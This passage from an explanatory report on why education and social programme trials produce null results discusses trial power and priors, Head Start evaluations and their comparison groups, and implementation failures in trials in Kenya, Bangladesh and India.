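Adrian Simpson, an education researcher at Durham University, objected to the definition of "uninformative" instead. In *Whose Prior is it Anyway?*, he points out that the result depends on the prior, and that the people who designed the trials were mostly looking for larger effects. Among EEF trials that stated a target effect, the median target was 0.22 SD. With a more optimistic prior, twice as wide, the share of trials classed as uninformative falls from 40% to 29%. In *The value of consensus priors*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reply that trials are meant to inform other people, so the prior should be one that a reasonable outsider would accept. They tried twelve priors, and the uninformative share ranged from 28% to 57%.

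Their figures also weaken any defence of the programmes based on Simpson's objection. Under the more optimistic prior, more of the trials favour one conclusion or the other, but the share favouring no effect rises from 38% to 52%, while the share favouring an effect falls from 23% to 18%. If working programmes are expected to produce large gains, a small gain is evidence that the programme doesn't work.

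Other researchers wanted larger trials. Sanders and Ni Chonaire had already warned in *Powered to Detect Small Effect Sizes* (2015) that realistic effects in education were much smaller than the effects trials were designed to detect. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis considered larger samples impractical, noting that a trial would need nearly 20,000 pupils to detect an effect of 0.04 SD, even if the pupils were statistically independent. Sims accepted in *Informing Better Trial Design* (2020) that 40% of the trials were uninformative, but argued that larger trials were feasible and affordable, and that Lortie-Forgues, Inglis and others had dismissed them because of a miscalculation.

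By 2026 Sims, Inglis and Lortie-Forgues were writing together. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues measured the confidence intervals in 119 EEF trials published up to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision. Nevill had said that the trials were growing, and What Works had reported that their effective size almost doubled in 2014. But it calculated effective size from an assumed intraclass correlation, so the published intervals are better evidence of the precision the trials achieved.

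Sims and colleagues now want most randomised trials to test theories, using outcome measures close to what the programme teaches, rather than relying mainly on larger samples. Effects on such measures are typically larger (0.17 SD, against 0.10 SD on broad tests) and so easier to detect. They cite two English trials of handwriting practice, which was supposed to improve children's writing by making handwriting quicker and less effortful. It improved neither writing nor handwriting speed, and a cheaper experiment on speed alone could have shown beforehand that the practice did not increase it. But success on a narrow test may not carry over to the exams that matter to pupils. Nevill insists on comparable headline measures for much the same reason.

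For programmes already in wide use, they recommend using existing records to compare schools that adopted the programme with similar schools that did not. These comparisons can include far more schools than a trial. The schools may differ in other ways because they were not assigned by lottery, but when researchers checked such comparisons against randomised trials of 14 programmes, the typical bias was only 0.03 SD. That is less than half the standard error of the average trial in the 2019 review, but it is also half the size of the average effect. The confidence interval does not account for this bias, so a very large study could produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

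### What a non-significant result does to the odds

A null result is weaker evidence against a programme when the trial had low power. If 100 of 1,000 programmes have a worthwhile effect and the other 900 have none, trials with 80% power would detect 80 of the 100 and miss 20. Of the 900 ineffective programmes, 5% would produce a significant result by chance and 855 would not. Only 20 of the 875 non-significant results would then come from programmes that work, so such a result lowers the chance that a programme works from 10% to about 2%. With 30% power, the trials would miss 70 effective programmes, and a non-significant result would lower the chance only to 70 in 925, or about 8%.

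| Chance that the programme works, before the trial | After a non-significant result, 80% power | After a non-significant result, 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 25% | 7% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% |

A critic who says that a programme has only an 8% chance of working, after a null result from a trial with 30% power, is mostly repeating what they believed beforehand. The long record of disappointing evaluations may justify their pessimism, but the trial adds very little support. A defender who started out thinking the chance was 50% can reasonably remain undecided after the same result, but should be doubtful if the trial had 80% power.

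Calculating with Bayes factors gives the same answers. A Bayes factor is the number by which a trial's result multiplies the odds that the effect exists. For a non-significant result, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, when power is 80%, and 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, when power is 30%. On Jeffreys's scale, evidence with a Bayes factor of 0.74 is hardly worth mentioning.

This arithmetic uses only the fact that a result was not significant, not the estimate itself. One of the English trials tested Embedding Formative Assessment, which trains teachers to check pupils' understanding as they teach. Sims and colleagues report an estimated effect of 0.10 SD, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21 SD. The result is not significant, but under the prior used for the 141 trials its Bayes factor is a little over 2, so it slightly raises the chance that the programme works.

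### Who sets the smallest effect worth having

All these methods require someone to decide which effects matter. In Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) trials, the evaluator leads the design, working with the foundation and the organisation that delivers the programme. The EEF's *Evaluators Guide* (2025) requires every team to base its sample size on conventional power calculations, so that trial sizes do not vary much between teams. But the same formula gives very different sample sizes for different target effects.

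According to Spinner and Duff, most EEF trials so far have aimed to detect 0.2 SD, more than three times the average effect in the 2019 review. They now advise evaluators to choose a target effect that is both realistic and cost-effective, but these criteria can imply very different targets. A programme might realistically add 0.15 SD but need to add only 0.05 SD to justify its cost, and a trial designed to detect 0.15 SD could easily miss a smaller gain that was still worth the money. Spinner and Duff also let teams accept a smaller sample, based on the largest effect the programme could reasonably be expected to have. Such a trial has 80% power only if the effect is that large, so a non-significant result would not rule out a smaller benefit.

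Evaluators should base the target effect on the programme's cost and fix it before they see the results, when neither side knows which figure would suit it. Suppose a school's best alternative use of £100 per pupil would raise scores by 0.05 SD, and that gains are proportional to spending. A tutoring programme costing £400 per pupil then has to add 0.20 SD to be worth choosing, and a £40 programme only 0.02 SD. In the design used earlier, with 60 pupils per school and no baseline scores, detecting 0.20 SD takes about 130 schools and detecting 0.02 SD takes about 12,900, roughly half the schools in England. A trial of practical size can therefore give strong grounds for dropping the tutoring, but a non-significant result from the same trial is hardly a reason to stop the £40 programme.

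## What the programme was compared with

A trial measures the difference between two conditions, so its result depends on both, even if the trial is large enough to detect any effect worth paying for. A preschool may have no measurable effect because it teaches children nothing, or because the children who missed out on a place learned just as much somewhere else. Researchers have argued over the comparison behind Head Start's results since 1969, first about whether the two groups of children were alike to begin with, and more recently about what the comparison group did instead.

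### The Westinghouse study

Head Start began in the summer of 1965. In 1968 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the programme, ordered a national evaluation. According to *Assessing the Evaluations of Early Childhood Education Programs*, many people thought the earlier studies were "limited in scope and weak in design". The Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University won the contract and tested children who had attended Head Start between 1965 and 1968, along with a matched sample of children from the same grades and schools who had not.

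On 19 February 1969 President Nixon told Congress that the programme's long-term effect appeared "extremely weak" in preliminary results. Williams and Evans (1969), in *The Politics of Evaluation*, describe the public controversy that followed in Congress, the executive branch and the research community, much of it about statistical technique.

The psychologists Campbell and Erlebacher raised the best-known technical objection in 1970. Head Start took the neediest children, so evaluators had to draw their comparison group from children who were, on average, more able. Campbell and Erlebacher argued that matching could not correct for this difference and would make the programme look harmful. Barnow (1972), in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*, turned their argument into a simple model.

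Suppose Head Start children's true ability averages 4 on some scale and the comparison children's averages 6. Within each group, half of the variation in test scores reflects differences in true ability and the rest is chance error. The evaluator pairs children from the two groups who each scored 5 before the programme.

These children have the same score but probably differ in ability. The Head Start child scored one point above her group's average, and on average half of such a lead is luck, so her expected ability is 4.5. The comparison child scored one point below his group's average, and on average half of such a shortfall is bad luck, so his expected ability is 5.5. Suppose that Head Start adds half a point to the ability of every child who attends. On a later test the Head Start children will average 5.0 and their matched partners 5.5, so the programme will appear to have lowered scores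 by half a point.

Statisticians call this drift back towards the group average regression to the mean, and the false effect it produces a regression artefact. In Barnow's model its size is

false effect = −(1 − reliability) × (gap between the groups' average abilities)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences. Here that is −0.5 × 2, or −1 point.

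A larger sample does not remove this bias. Barnow simulated 2,000 children in a programme with no effect, and the standard analysis gave an estimate of −0.9955 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.13 to −0.87, so the study would have reported a precise and statistically significant effect that did not exist. The gap here is unrealistically wide. With a gap of 0.5 SD and a reliability of 0.8, the false effect would be −0.1 SD, which could still hide a modest benefit.

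The evaluators' defence was mostly practical. The agency wanted national results for children who had already been through the programme, so it was too late to assign places at random. John Evans, who headed evaluation at the agency, and his colleague Jeffry Schiller replied to Campbell and Erlebacher that officials would judge Head Start with or without such studies, and would rely on anecdotes if they had none.

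Another defence was statistical. Barnow showed that the bias depends on how children got their places. If centres had tested every applicant and admitted those below a cut-off, an evaluator could adjust for the test score and estimate the effect correctly, because a place in Head Start would give no information about a child's ability beyond the score. When Barnow simulated this rule for a programme with no effect, the estimate was 0.02 points. When the simulated centres chose children by their true ability, it was −1.28. But the evaluator has to know the rule and have the scores, and the Westinghouse researchers had tested nobody before the programme began.

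Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Gibbs (2026), reviewing six decades of research in *Early Learning Across Decades*, notes that families eligible for Head Start are disadvantaged, but that the eligible families who seek and get a place may have advantages that researchers cannot see. The disadvantage makes the programme look worse than it is, while any hidden advantages make it look better. Campbell and Erlebacher therefore gave a good reason to distrust the Westinghouse estimate, but no evidence that Head Start worked.

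### The Head Start Impact Study

A lottery removes this problem. Congress ordered a study of Head Start in 1998, and in autumn 2002 its researchers held a lottery for places among 4,667 three- and four-year-olds who had applied to oversubscribed centres. The sample was nationally representative, and few centres were ineligible for lack of demand. In 2002, 85% of Head Start children attended programmes with more applicants than places. The researchers followed the children who won places and those who did not into third grade.

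Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, reanalysed the scores of 3,571 of these children, using an average of two standard tests. Their estimates are below, in standard deviations (SD). The 95% intervals in brackets are based on their standard errors.

| | Effect of the offer | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| First year, three-year-olds | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.36) |
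| First year, four-year-olds | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.30) |
| First grade, three-year-olds | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.10) | 0.11 (−0.08 to 0.30) |
| First grade, four-year-olds | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) |

The early gains are clear. By first grade, the effect of the offer is a null result if a gain of up to 0.13 SD is too small to matter. The effect of taking part is inconclusive, because for the younger group it could be as large as 0.3 SD. Many children who lost the lottery at three applied again, so the offer changed fewer children's experience over time, which widened the interval around the effect of taking part.

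By third grade, Head Start showed even fewer effects. Burke and Muhlhausen (2013), in *Head Start Impact Evaluation Report Finally Released*, reviewed each outcome for the Heritage Foundation. On 11 measures of reading, language and mathematics, neither age group showed a significant effect. On other outcomes they found a few differences, such as less aggressive behaviour at home and worse relations with other children in the older group. They concluded that the government had produced "definitive evidence" of failure and that the programme should end.

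Burke and Muhlhausen also reported that access to Head Start had harmed children on a few measures. Critics still repeat this claim, but the evidence for it is weak. Burke and Muhlhausen list about 45 third-grade outcomes for each of two age groups. If Head Start had no effect on any of them, around four or five of the 90 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. They found six, four favourable to Head Start and two unfavourable, so neither the benefits nor the harms can be distinguished from chance.

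### Where the other children went

The lottery made the groups alike, but it did not keep the comparison group at home. Kline and Walters worked out where children spent the first year:

| | Offered a place | Not offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82% | 14% |
| Another preschool | 8% | 32% |
| No preschool | 10% | 55% |

Nearly half of the comparison group went to preschool, including one child in seven who got into Head Start by another route. The offer moved about 69 children in 100 into Head Start. Of these, 23 (34%) would otherwise have gone to another preschool and about 46 would have stayed at home.

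In slides on the same research, Kline and Walters (2016) put this share at 28% for three-year-olds and 41% for four-year-olds, who had more state programmes open to them. A year later, when the younger children were four, only 13% of those who had lost the lottery and 8% of those who had won it were not in preschool. For the younger group, the first-grade results therefore largely test the effect of starting preschool a year earlier.

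Kline and Walters show that the effect of taking part is a weighted average. If S is the share of children drawn from other preschools,

effect of taking part = S × (effect compared with other preschools) + (1 − S) × (effect compared with home care)

They estimate the first-year effect for both age groups together at about 0.37 SD compared with home care and about zero compared with other preschools. With S at 0.34, the formula gives 0.34 × 0 + 0.66 × 0.37, or 0.24 SD, which is close to the 0.247 SD they measured directly.

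The lottery directly measures Head Start's overall effect, but not its separate effects compared with home care and with other preschools, because nobody randomly assigned children to those alternatives. Kline and Walters had to infer the separate effects from differences between places and families. In a hypothetical town, 20% of the children drawn into Head Start would otherwise attend other preschools, the rest would be in home care, and the effect of taking part is 0.30 SD. In a second town, 60% would otherwise attend other preschools, and the effect is 0.15 SD. If the two underlying effects are the same in both towns, they must be zero compared with other preschools and 0.375 SD compared with home care.

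Kline and Walters tested the assumption that the underlying effects were the same everywhere and rejected it in the real data. They replaced it with a weaker one, that the unobserved reasons for choosing a preschool are related to test scores in the same way across all types of family and site. This makes the estimate of 0.37 SD less secure than the estimate of 0.247 SD. The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, since Kline and Walters report that Feller and colleagues, using another method and only a vocabulary test, found 0.21 SD compared with home care and again almost nothing compared with other preschools.

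This split is more credible than most subgroup findings because there was an obvious reason to expect it. Moving a child from one publicly funded preschool to a similar one should change less than moving a child from home care to preschool. Without such a reason, a benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence, because researchers who look for one after a disappointing average can usually find it.

### Counting what is saved elsewhere

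Substitution also affects the cost. When a child leaves a state preschool for Head Start, the government pays for a new place but may stop paying for the old one. Kline and Walters compare what the children gain with what the government spends after such savings:

benefit-cost ratio = extra after-tax earnings ÷ (cost of a Head Start place − savings at other preschools − extra tax revenue)

They assume that a gain of 1 SD in test scores raises lifetime earnings by 10% and that a place costs $8,000. Their published ratios imply roughly $5,500 per child in extra after-tax earnings and $3,000 in extra tax. Without the savings, the net cost is about $5,000 and the ratio is 1.10, so the extra after-tax earnings only slightly exceed the net cost.

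Kline and Walters assume that a place in another preschool costs the government 75% as much as one in Head Start, or $6,000. Since 34% of the children free up such a place, the average saving is about $2,000 per child. Including this saving lowers the net cost to $3,000 and raises the ratio to 1.84, although the children's test scores are the same in both calculations.

The 75% is uncertain. Kline and Walters base it on the share of other preschools with public funding, but their slides show no funding information for more than a third of the preschools these children would have attended. If the figure is 50%, the ratio is 1.50.

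If other preschools are also full, a place that one child gives up goes to another child, and the government saves nothing. Kline and Walters estimate that the second child, coming from home care, would gain 0.29 SD, and that including this gain brings the ratio to 2.02. If the second child gained nothing, the ratio would return to 1.10.

The best objection to the calculation is that it uses gains in first-year test scores, which had largely faded by first grade. Kline and Walters chose first-year scores because they gave the most precise estimates and because they best predicted adult earnings in research on Tennessee's small classes. Someone who believes that a faded gain is worth nothing will put the benefit at zero, and savings elsewhere cannot justify a programme with no benefit. Whether early gains can return in adulthood is a separate dispute.

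### What does one more place add?

Defenders of Head Start sometimes treat substitution, in which children in the comparison group attend other preschools, as a fault in the trial. On this view, the true effect is the larger one found when the programme is compared with home care.

The case against this defence is strong. About a third of parents who miss out on Head Start find another preschool, and they would do the same if the government had funded fewer places. A comparison group kept at home would have shown what Head Start adds in a country with no other preschools, which is of little use to a government deciding how to spend money in a country that has them. If a child can get much the same education at another preschool, a Head Start place adds little, and a small estimate is correct. Kline and Walters, whose work the defenders cite, write that substitution "is not a design flaw of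 evaluations" but a feature of the setting that policymakers have to take into account.

This reasoning also limits what the critics can conclude. A small difference between two preschools is not evidence that either is bad for children or teaches them nothing. A new drug that does no better than an existing one may still be far better than no treatment. A critic who accepts that moving children between preschools has a small benefit should also accept that its net cost is small.

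The right comparison depends on the decision. Gibbs makes this point with two governments: one that wants to add places where few children attend preschool should look at the comparison with home care, while one that wants to improve Head Start should ask whether it outperforms the alternatives. The estimates for the first year, in SD, line up with the decisions like this:

| Decision | Relevant comparison | Estimated effect |
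|---|---|---|
| Fund a few more places, in conditions like those of 2002 | Whatever each family would otherwise choose | 0.25 |
| Open centres where there is no other preschool | Home care | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| Move Head Start children into other preschools | Other preschools | About zero |
| Close Head Start everywhere | Whatever is left when every family looks at once | Not measured |

Head Start could also recruit families who do not usually apply. Kline and Walters estimate that children whose families are less inclined to choose the programme would gain more from it. If better transport or advertising attracted these families without raising the cost per child, the benefit-cost ratio would be above 2. If doubling enrolment this way raised the cost per child by half, the ratio would be about 1.

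The alternatives to Head Start have also changed over time. In 1965 about 10% of American children attended preschool, and about one Head Start family in ten had no running water at home. Gibbs reports that 60% of children now attend preschool and that 44 states run public programmes, which enrol 37% of four-year-olds and 8% of three-year-olds. Head Start has changed too, with longer hours and more teaching of early reading and arithmetic. If the alternatives have improved faster than Head Start, its measured effect will have shrunk even though the programme itself is better. The 2002 trial's results were weaker than those for children of the 1960s, but that difference does not by itself show that Head Start has deteriorated.

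The same trend could weaken the case for a federal programme. Kline and Walters point out that if nearly every child who missed out on Head Start went to an equally good state preschool, the choice between the two would depend on cost, and state programmes are often cheaper.

### The case for closure in 2026

In a June 2026 paper, the Heritage Foundation again called on Congress to end Head Start. Its main evidence on children's progress is the 2002 trial, which it describes as the most rigorous study of the programme. It gives less weight to research that finds long-term benefits because that research did not use random assignment. This is a reasonable way to rank studies by how well they make two groups alike, but random assignment does not determine what the comparison group received. A third of the trial's comparison group were in other preschools, a fact that does not appear in the paper's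 main text.

The omission matters because closing the programme is the only decision in the table that the trial did not test. The researchers withheld places from a few children at each of several hundred centres, and those children could look for places in other preschools, which were operating as usual. Head Start had 715,873 funded places in 2024. If all of them disappeared together, many families would compete for the same alternatives, and more children would presumably end up at home. For children who stayed at home, the relevant estimate is the loss of 0.21 to 0.37 SD in the first year. States would also have to pay for any extra places they provided, which would reduce taxpayers' net saving from closing the federal programme.

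The Heritage Foundation's second proposal, which fits the evidence much better, is to let parents spend their child's share of the money at a preschool of their choice until Congress ends the programme. The foundation puts the median cost of a Head Start preschool place at $14,532 a year, against an average of about $12,500 for a four-year-old at an ordinary childcare centre. If other preschools do as much for children as Head Start and cost less, paying for those instead is sensible. The best evidence for this proposal is the estimate that Head Start has about zero effect compared with other preschools, although the Heritage Foundation does not use it.

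That estimate comes from children whose parents had already found another preschool, often a state programme. A private centre that accepts vouchers may not be as good. A voucher also does not help families who have no preschool in their district to use it at, or who would not look for one.

Old figures can also mislead the programme's defenders. The ratio of 1.84 was calculated using a cost of $8,000, and the current cost is more than 80% higher. Unless the value of the children's extra earnings and the savings at other preschools have grown as fast, the ratio is now lower. A new estimate would need current costs and, above all, current data on where the children would otherwise go.

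## Whether the programme was delivered as designed

Even with the right comparison group, a trial can test something other than the programme its designers intended. Staff may skip sessions, start months late or sign up the wrong people. Defenders of a programme often explain a null result this way, and in some well-documented cases they have good evidence.

### Implementation failure and theory failure

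Rossi's explanations rest on the distinction between implementation failure and theory failure, which is older than his laws. The American sociologist Edward Suchman drew it in the 1960s, and the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss developed it in the 1970s in terms of the process a programme is meant to start. Implementation has failed if that process never starts, and the theory has failed if the process starts but doesn't lead to the intended result.

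In statistics, a type I error is finding an effect that does not exist, and a type II error is missing one that does. In 1980 Dobson and Cook warned of a "type III error", which is evaluating a programme that was not properly delivered. Using a larger sample does not prevent this error.

Deshpande and Dizon-Ross, in *Nurturing the null*, describe an unusually clear theory failure. They told American parents of children on disability benefits that the payments might stop when the child turned 18. They and the experts they surveyed expected the parents to invest more in the child's education and job preparation. The parents understood the message and changed their beliefs, but did not change what they invested. In a follow-up survey, many said they would make up the lost income by working more themselves, and many seemed to be doing all they could for the child already. Because the information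 had reached the parents, the mistake was in the theory of how they would respond.

### What delivery records can show

Evaluators usually measure take-up, dose and fidelity. Take-up is the share of people offered a programme who join it, and low take-up dilutes the effect of the offer. Dose is how much each participant received, such as the number of visits or months. Fidelity is how closely staff followed the design. Evaluators judge it by watching sessions or by asking staff to fill in checklists, which is cheaper but less reliable.

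Data on dose and fidelity are easy to misuse. Suppose a parenting course has no effect. Half the families offered it attend every session, and their children average 60 on some test. The other half drop out, and their children average 50. The comparison group contains both kinds of family, and its children average 55. A researcher who compares the full attenders with the whole comparison group will wrongly conclude that the course adds 5 points.

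Axford, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials*, list this kind of analysis among the common responses to a disappointing trial. They accept that better delivery tends to go with better outcomes and that the link is worth studying. But the attenders should be compared with the families in the comparison group who would have attended if invited. Researchers can't observe which families those are, so they have to predict it from what they knew about each family beforehand.

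A cleaner approach is to randomise the dose, or to randomise who delivers the programme. A trial in Kenya did both.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Several trials had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers cost far less than civil servants, and in theory they work harder because a school can decline to renew their contracts. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund such teachers. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) report on the pilot in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. They randomly assigned 192 state primary schools to three equal groups. Schools in the first group each received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, those in the second received one on the same terms through the government, and those in the third received none.

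After 17 months, the charity's schools were 0.18 SD ahead of the comparison schools in English and mathematics, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.36. The government's schools were 0.02 SD ahead, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.20. Because the teachers worked in different grades at different times, pupils' intended exposure varied randomly between zero and 17 months. Full exposure raised scores by 0.17 SD in the charity's schools and by almost nothing in the government's.

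The evidence that the charity succeeded where the government failed is weaker than the usual account suggests. The government's result is inconclusive by itself, since its interval includes gains larger than the charity's estimate. The gap between the two, 0.16 SD, is not significant at the 5% level in this analysis, though it is in another that compares each school with its own earlier results. The gap also depends on adjusting for earlier scores, as the unadjusted estimates are 0.15 and 0.12 SD, which are practically the same. Adjusting is right because the government's schools happened to start ahead, but a finding that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution.

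If the gap is real, the usual delivery records would not have shown it. In both groups, nearly nine schools in ten hired a teacher, and about 70% of the teachers stayed in the intended grades throughout. Class sizes fell by about the same small amount. The groups differed in things a checklist might easily leave out. The government paid its teachers three months late on average, compared with two months for the charity, and fewer of its schools had a monitoring visit (85% against 96%).

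In October 2010 the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union responded with a lawsuit and eventually a national strike. In September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The teachers in the trial were not part of this deal, but 38% of those in the government's group believed the union represented their interests, compared with 15% in the charity's group. A teacher on a short contract has little reason to work harder if she expects the job to become permanent.

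Bold and colleagues attribute about half the gap to this backlash. They found that the government's results were worse where the teacher had contact with the union or worked beside one of the 18,000. This evidence is suggestive, since nobody randomised contact with the union. They also note that pupils of teachers who felt represented by the union gained 0.21 SD less, which is about the size of the whole gap. But the share of teachers who felt this way was only 23 percentage points higher in the government's group, so the difference accounts for about 0.05 SD, or less than a third of the gap.

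On paper, the government delivered the programme almost as well as the charity did. By Weiss's definition it may still have been an implementation failure, because the contracts probably never started the intended process, in which teachers would work to keep their jobs.

### Loans for seasonal migration in Bangladesh

Good records hid a similar problem in No Lean Season, a programme in northern Bangladesh. Farm work is scarce there in the months before the main harvest, and many poor families eat less. Some send a man to work elsewhere, but others can't afford the bus fare. The programme lent landless families about $12, interest-free, for the journey.

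*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compares the programme's early trials with its expansion. In 2008 and 2014, the offer of help raised the share of households sending a migrant by about 22 to 40 percentage points, from around 35%. In 2017, a local microfinance organisation expanded the programme to about 158,000 eligible households. That year, the effect in the original districts was 4 points and not statistically significant. In 2018, it was 12 points in those districts and about zero in the new ones.

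According to the organisation's own records, around 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated in 2018, the same share as in 2008. But programmes with identical records can have very different effects. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 35 will send a migrant with or without a loan, 25 will do so only with a loan, and 40 never will. A loan officer has 40 loans to give. If 25 go to households that need one and 15 to households that would have sent a migrant anyway, the number of households sending a migrant rises from 35 to 60. If only 5 go to households that need one and 35 to the others, it rises to 40. The officer reports 40 loans and 40 migrants in both cases.

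Mitchell and colleagues think the officers drifted towards the second pattern. In 2017, 85% of them had a target for the number of loans, and a household that already plans to travel is the easiest way to meet one. The targets went in 2018, but officers who made few loans were still unlikely to keep their jobs. In that year's survey only about half of eligible households remembered an offer, and those most likely to remember were the kind that migrate anyway. (The records imply that about 60% actually received a loan. The survey drew up its own list of eligible households, which may explain part of the discrepancy.)

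They estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have migrated anyway as into those that needed the loan to migrate. This estimate assumes that households needing the loan were as common in 2018 as in the early trials. If they were less common, the effect would have shrunk even with perfect targeting. The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Untreated villages surrounded by treated ones sent slightly more migrants, so the loans were not crowding other people out, and changes in measured household characteristics since 2008 accounted for only about 4% of the decline in the effect.

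Mistargeting does not explain well why the loans had no detectable effect on households in the new districts. These households were about as likely to remember a loan offer as those in the original districts, and they looked similar in most other respects.

According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, the researchers already thought mistargeting was the most likely explanation when the 2017 results arrived. They were also considering that year's severe floods and the possibility that the programme could not work at scale for some unknown reason. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, did not know how much each had contributed. It had expected the programme to achieve 80% of the best early result, but lowered this to 40%, which halved its estimate of the programme's value for money. It also removed the programme from its list of top charities.

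### Vitamin A for a million children

The dispute over DEVTA, the largest trial of vitamin A ever run, was about whether the delivery records were accurate. Trials in the 1980s and early 1990s had suggested that a large dose every six months cuts deaths among young children by 20 to 30%. DEVTA tested vitamin A capsules and a deworming drug, delivered through state childcare centres in rural Uttar Pradesh, north India. In *Vitamin A supplementation every 6 months with retinol*, Awasthi, Peto and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 72 blocks (subdivisions of districts) to vitamin A, the deworming drug, both or neither. About a million children aged one to six were in the study at any time over five years, and roughly 25,000 died.

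The death rate in the vitamin A blocks was 0.96 times the rate in the others (interval 0.89 to 1.03). The companion report on deworming gave a similar figure, 0.95 (0.89 to 1.02). The vitamin A interval rules out a 20% reduction in deaths but allows an 11% reduction, or about three deaths prevented for every 1,000 children over the five years. Few people would call that too small to matter for such a cheap capsule, so DEVTA did not produce a null result in the strict sense, despite the trial's size.

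Awasthi and colleagues estimated coverage at 86%. Monitors made unannounced visits to a quarter of the centres on or just after each treatment day and found that 99% of those centres were handing out capsules. They later asked about named children and confirmed doses for 96% of those registered with a centre and 72% of those who were not.

Sommer, West and Martorell (2013), in *Vitamin A supplementation in Indian children*, did not believe that the vitamin A programme had been delivered as designed. The workers had less than half a day's training, and each of the 18 monitors had to oversee about 463 of them. Soon after the trial, a national survey found that only 6% of young children in the state had received vitamin A in the previous six months, and that only 22% of children in areas with a childcare worker had received any service from one. Sommer and colleagues also thought the trial suspiciously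 cheap, at 2 cents per child per year. The correct figure is 20 cents, because a million dollars was spread over a million children and five years, but that is still very little for a trial.

If a capsule cuts a child's risk of death by 25%, and the children who missed out were like the rest, coverage would have to be only 16% to explain the observed 4% reduction. Even for an 11% reduction, the most favourable end of the interval, coverage would have to be as low as 44%.

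Blood tests make coverage figures that low hard to believe. Among about 5,000 children tested, 13% in the comparison blocks were severely deficient in vitamin A, against 6% in the treated blocks. Even if a capsule cured severe deficiency in every child who swallowed one, about half the tested children must have swallowed one to produce that difference. The tests are weaker evidence about unregistered children, because most of the children tested were registered with a centre. But even if the critics were completely right and no unregistered child received a dose, overall coverage would have been about 56%. At that coverage, a capsule that cut deaths by 25% should have produced a reduction of about 14%, which is still outside the interval. A capsule that cut deaths by 20% would have produced a reduction just inside it. Unregistered children may also have been at higher risk, in which case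 missing them would have made the expected reduction slightly smaller.

In another letter to the *Lancet*, Sloan and Mitra argued that the monitors had probably missed many deaths. This would distort the ratio only if the monitors missed a larger share of deaths in one group than in the other. In a letter printed beside theirs, Benn, Fisker and Aaby (2013) suspected instead that vitamin A had become less useful as more children were vaccinated. They cited their own trial of 7,000 children in Guinea-Bissau, which found no overall effect.

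Mayo-Wilson, Imdad and colleagues (2013) accepted the complaint about delivery and showed how much the average reduction in deaths depends on the method of averaging. If researchers assume that every trial measures the same effect, DEVTA gets 65% of the weight and the average reduction is 12%. If they let the effect differ between places, DEVTA gets 14% of the weight and the average reduction is 26%. In a reply printed beside this letter, Awasthi and colleagues stood by the 86% and by their count of deaths. On balance, the blood tests support their position. Coverage may well have been lower than they reported, but probably not low enough to hide an effect as large as earlier trials had found.

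### Two programmes with careful delivery

In Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Liebman says poor delivery is not enough to explain null results, even though he runs a laboratory that helps governments deliver programmes better and so has reason to favour that explanation. He is struck by how often admired programmes show little or no effect even when people have worked hard on delivery. His examples include the Camden Coalition and Nurse-Family Partnership.

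The Camden Coalition, in New Jersey, sent nurses and social workers to visit people who were repeatedly in hospital, arrange their appointments and help them with services. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues published a randomised trial of 800 patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients offered the programme were readmitted, against 61.7% of the others. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 7.6. Admissions fell equally steeply in both groups after enrolment, as expected from regression to the mean.

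Staff were supposed to visit patients at home within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor within seven, but did so less than 30% of the time. Finkelstein and others therefore used insurance records to check whether the programme had at least improved care outside hospital. They found that the share of patients who saw a doctor or clinic within two weeks of discharge had risen by 15 percentage points. The intended process had started, at least in part, but readmissions had not fallen, which points towards theory failure.

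The programme's supporters largely accepted this, but replied that coordinating care achieves little when the housing and addiction treatment patients need are unavailable. A later analysis, co-written by Coalition researchers, reported fewer readmissions among patients who were likely to engage with the staff. It compared them with similar patients in the other group, as Axford and colleagues recommend. However, the researchers did the analysis after they knew the main result, so its finding is better treated as an idea to test in the next trial.

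Nurse-Family Partnership sends nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child is two. Margaret McConnell and colleagues randomly assigned more than 5,600 women in a trial of its expansion in South Carolina, published in *JAMA* in 2022. In the group offered visits, 26.9% of births had a bad outcome, such as a premature or underweight baby, against 26.1% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 3.1), so the visits, if they helped at all, probably prevented fewer than about one bad outcome in every 48 births.

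The best defence of the programme here is that its reputation rests more on what earlier trials found after birth, such as less child abuse and neglect, than on birth outcomes. That defence has little to do with how the programme was delivered. The South Carolina trial was also designed to measure injuries, signs of maltreatment and the spacing of births, and a null result on birth outcomes does not settle whether the programme improves these. It does weaken any case for the programme that relies on healthier births.

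### Poor delivery as part of the policy

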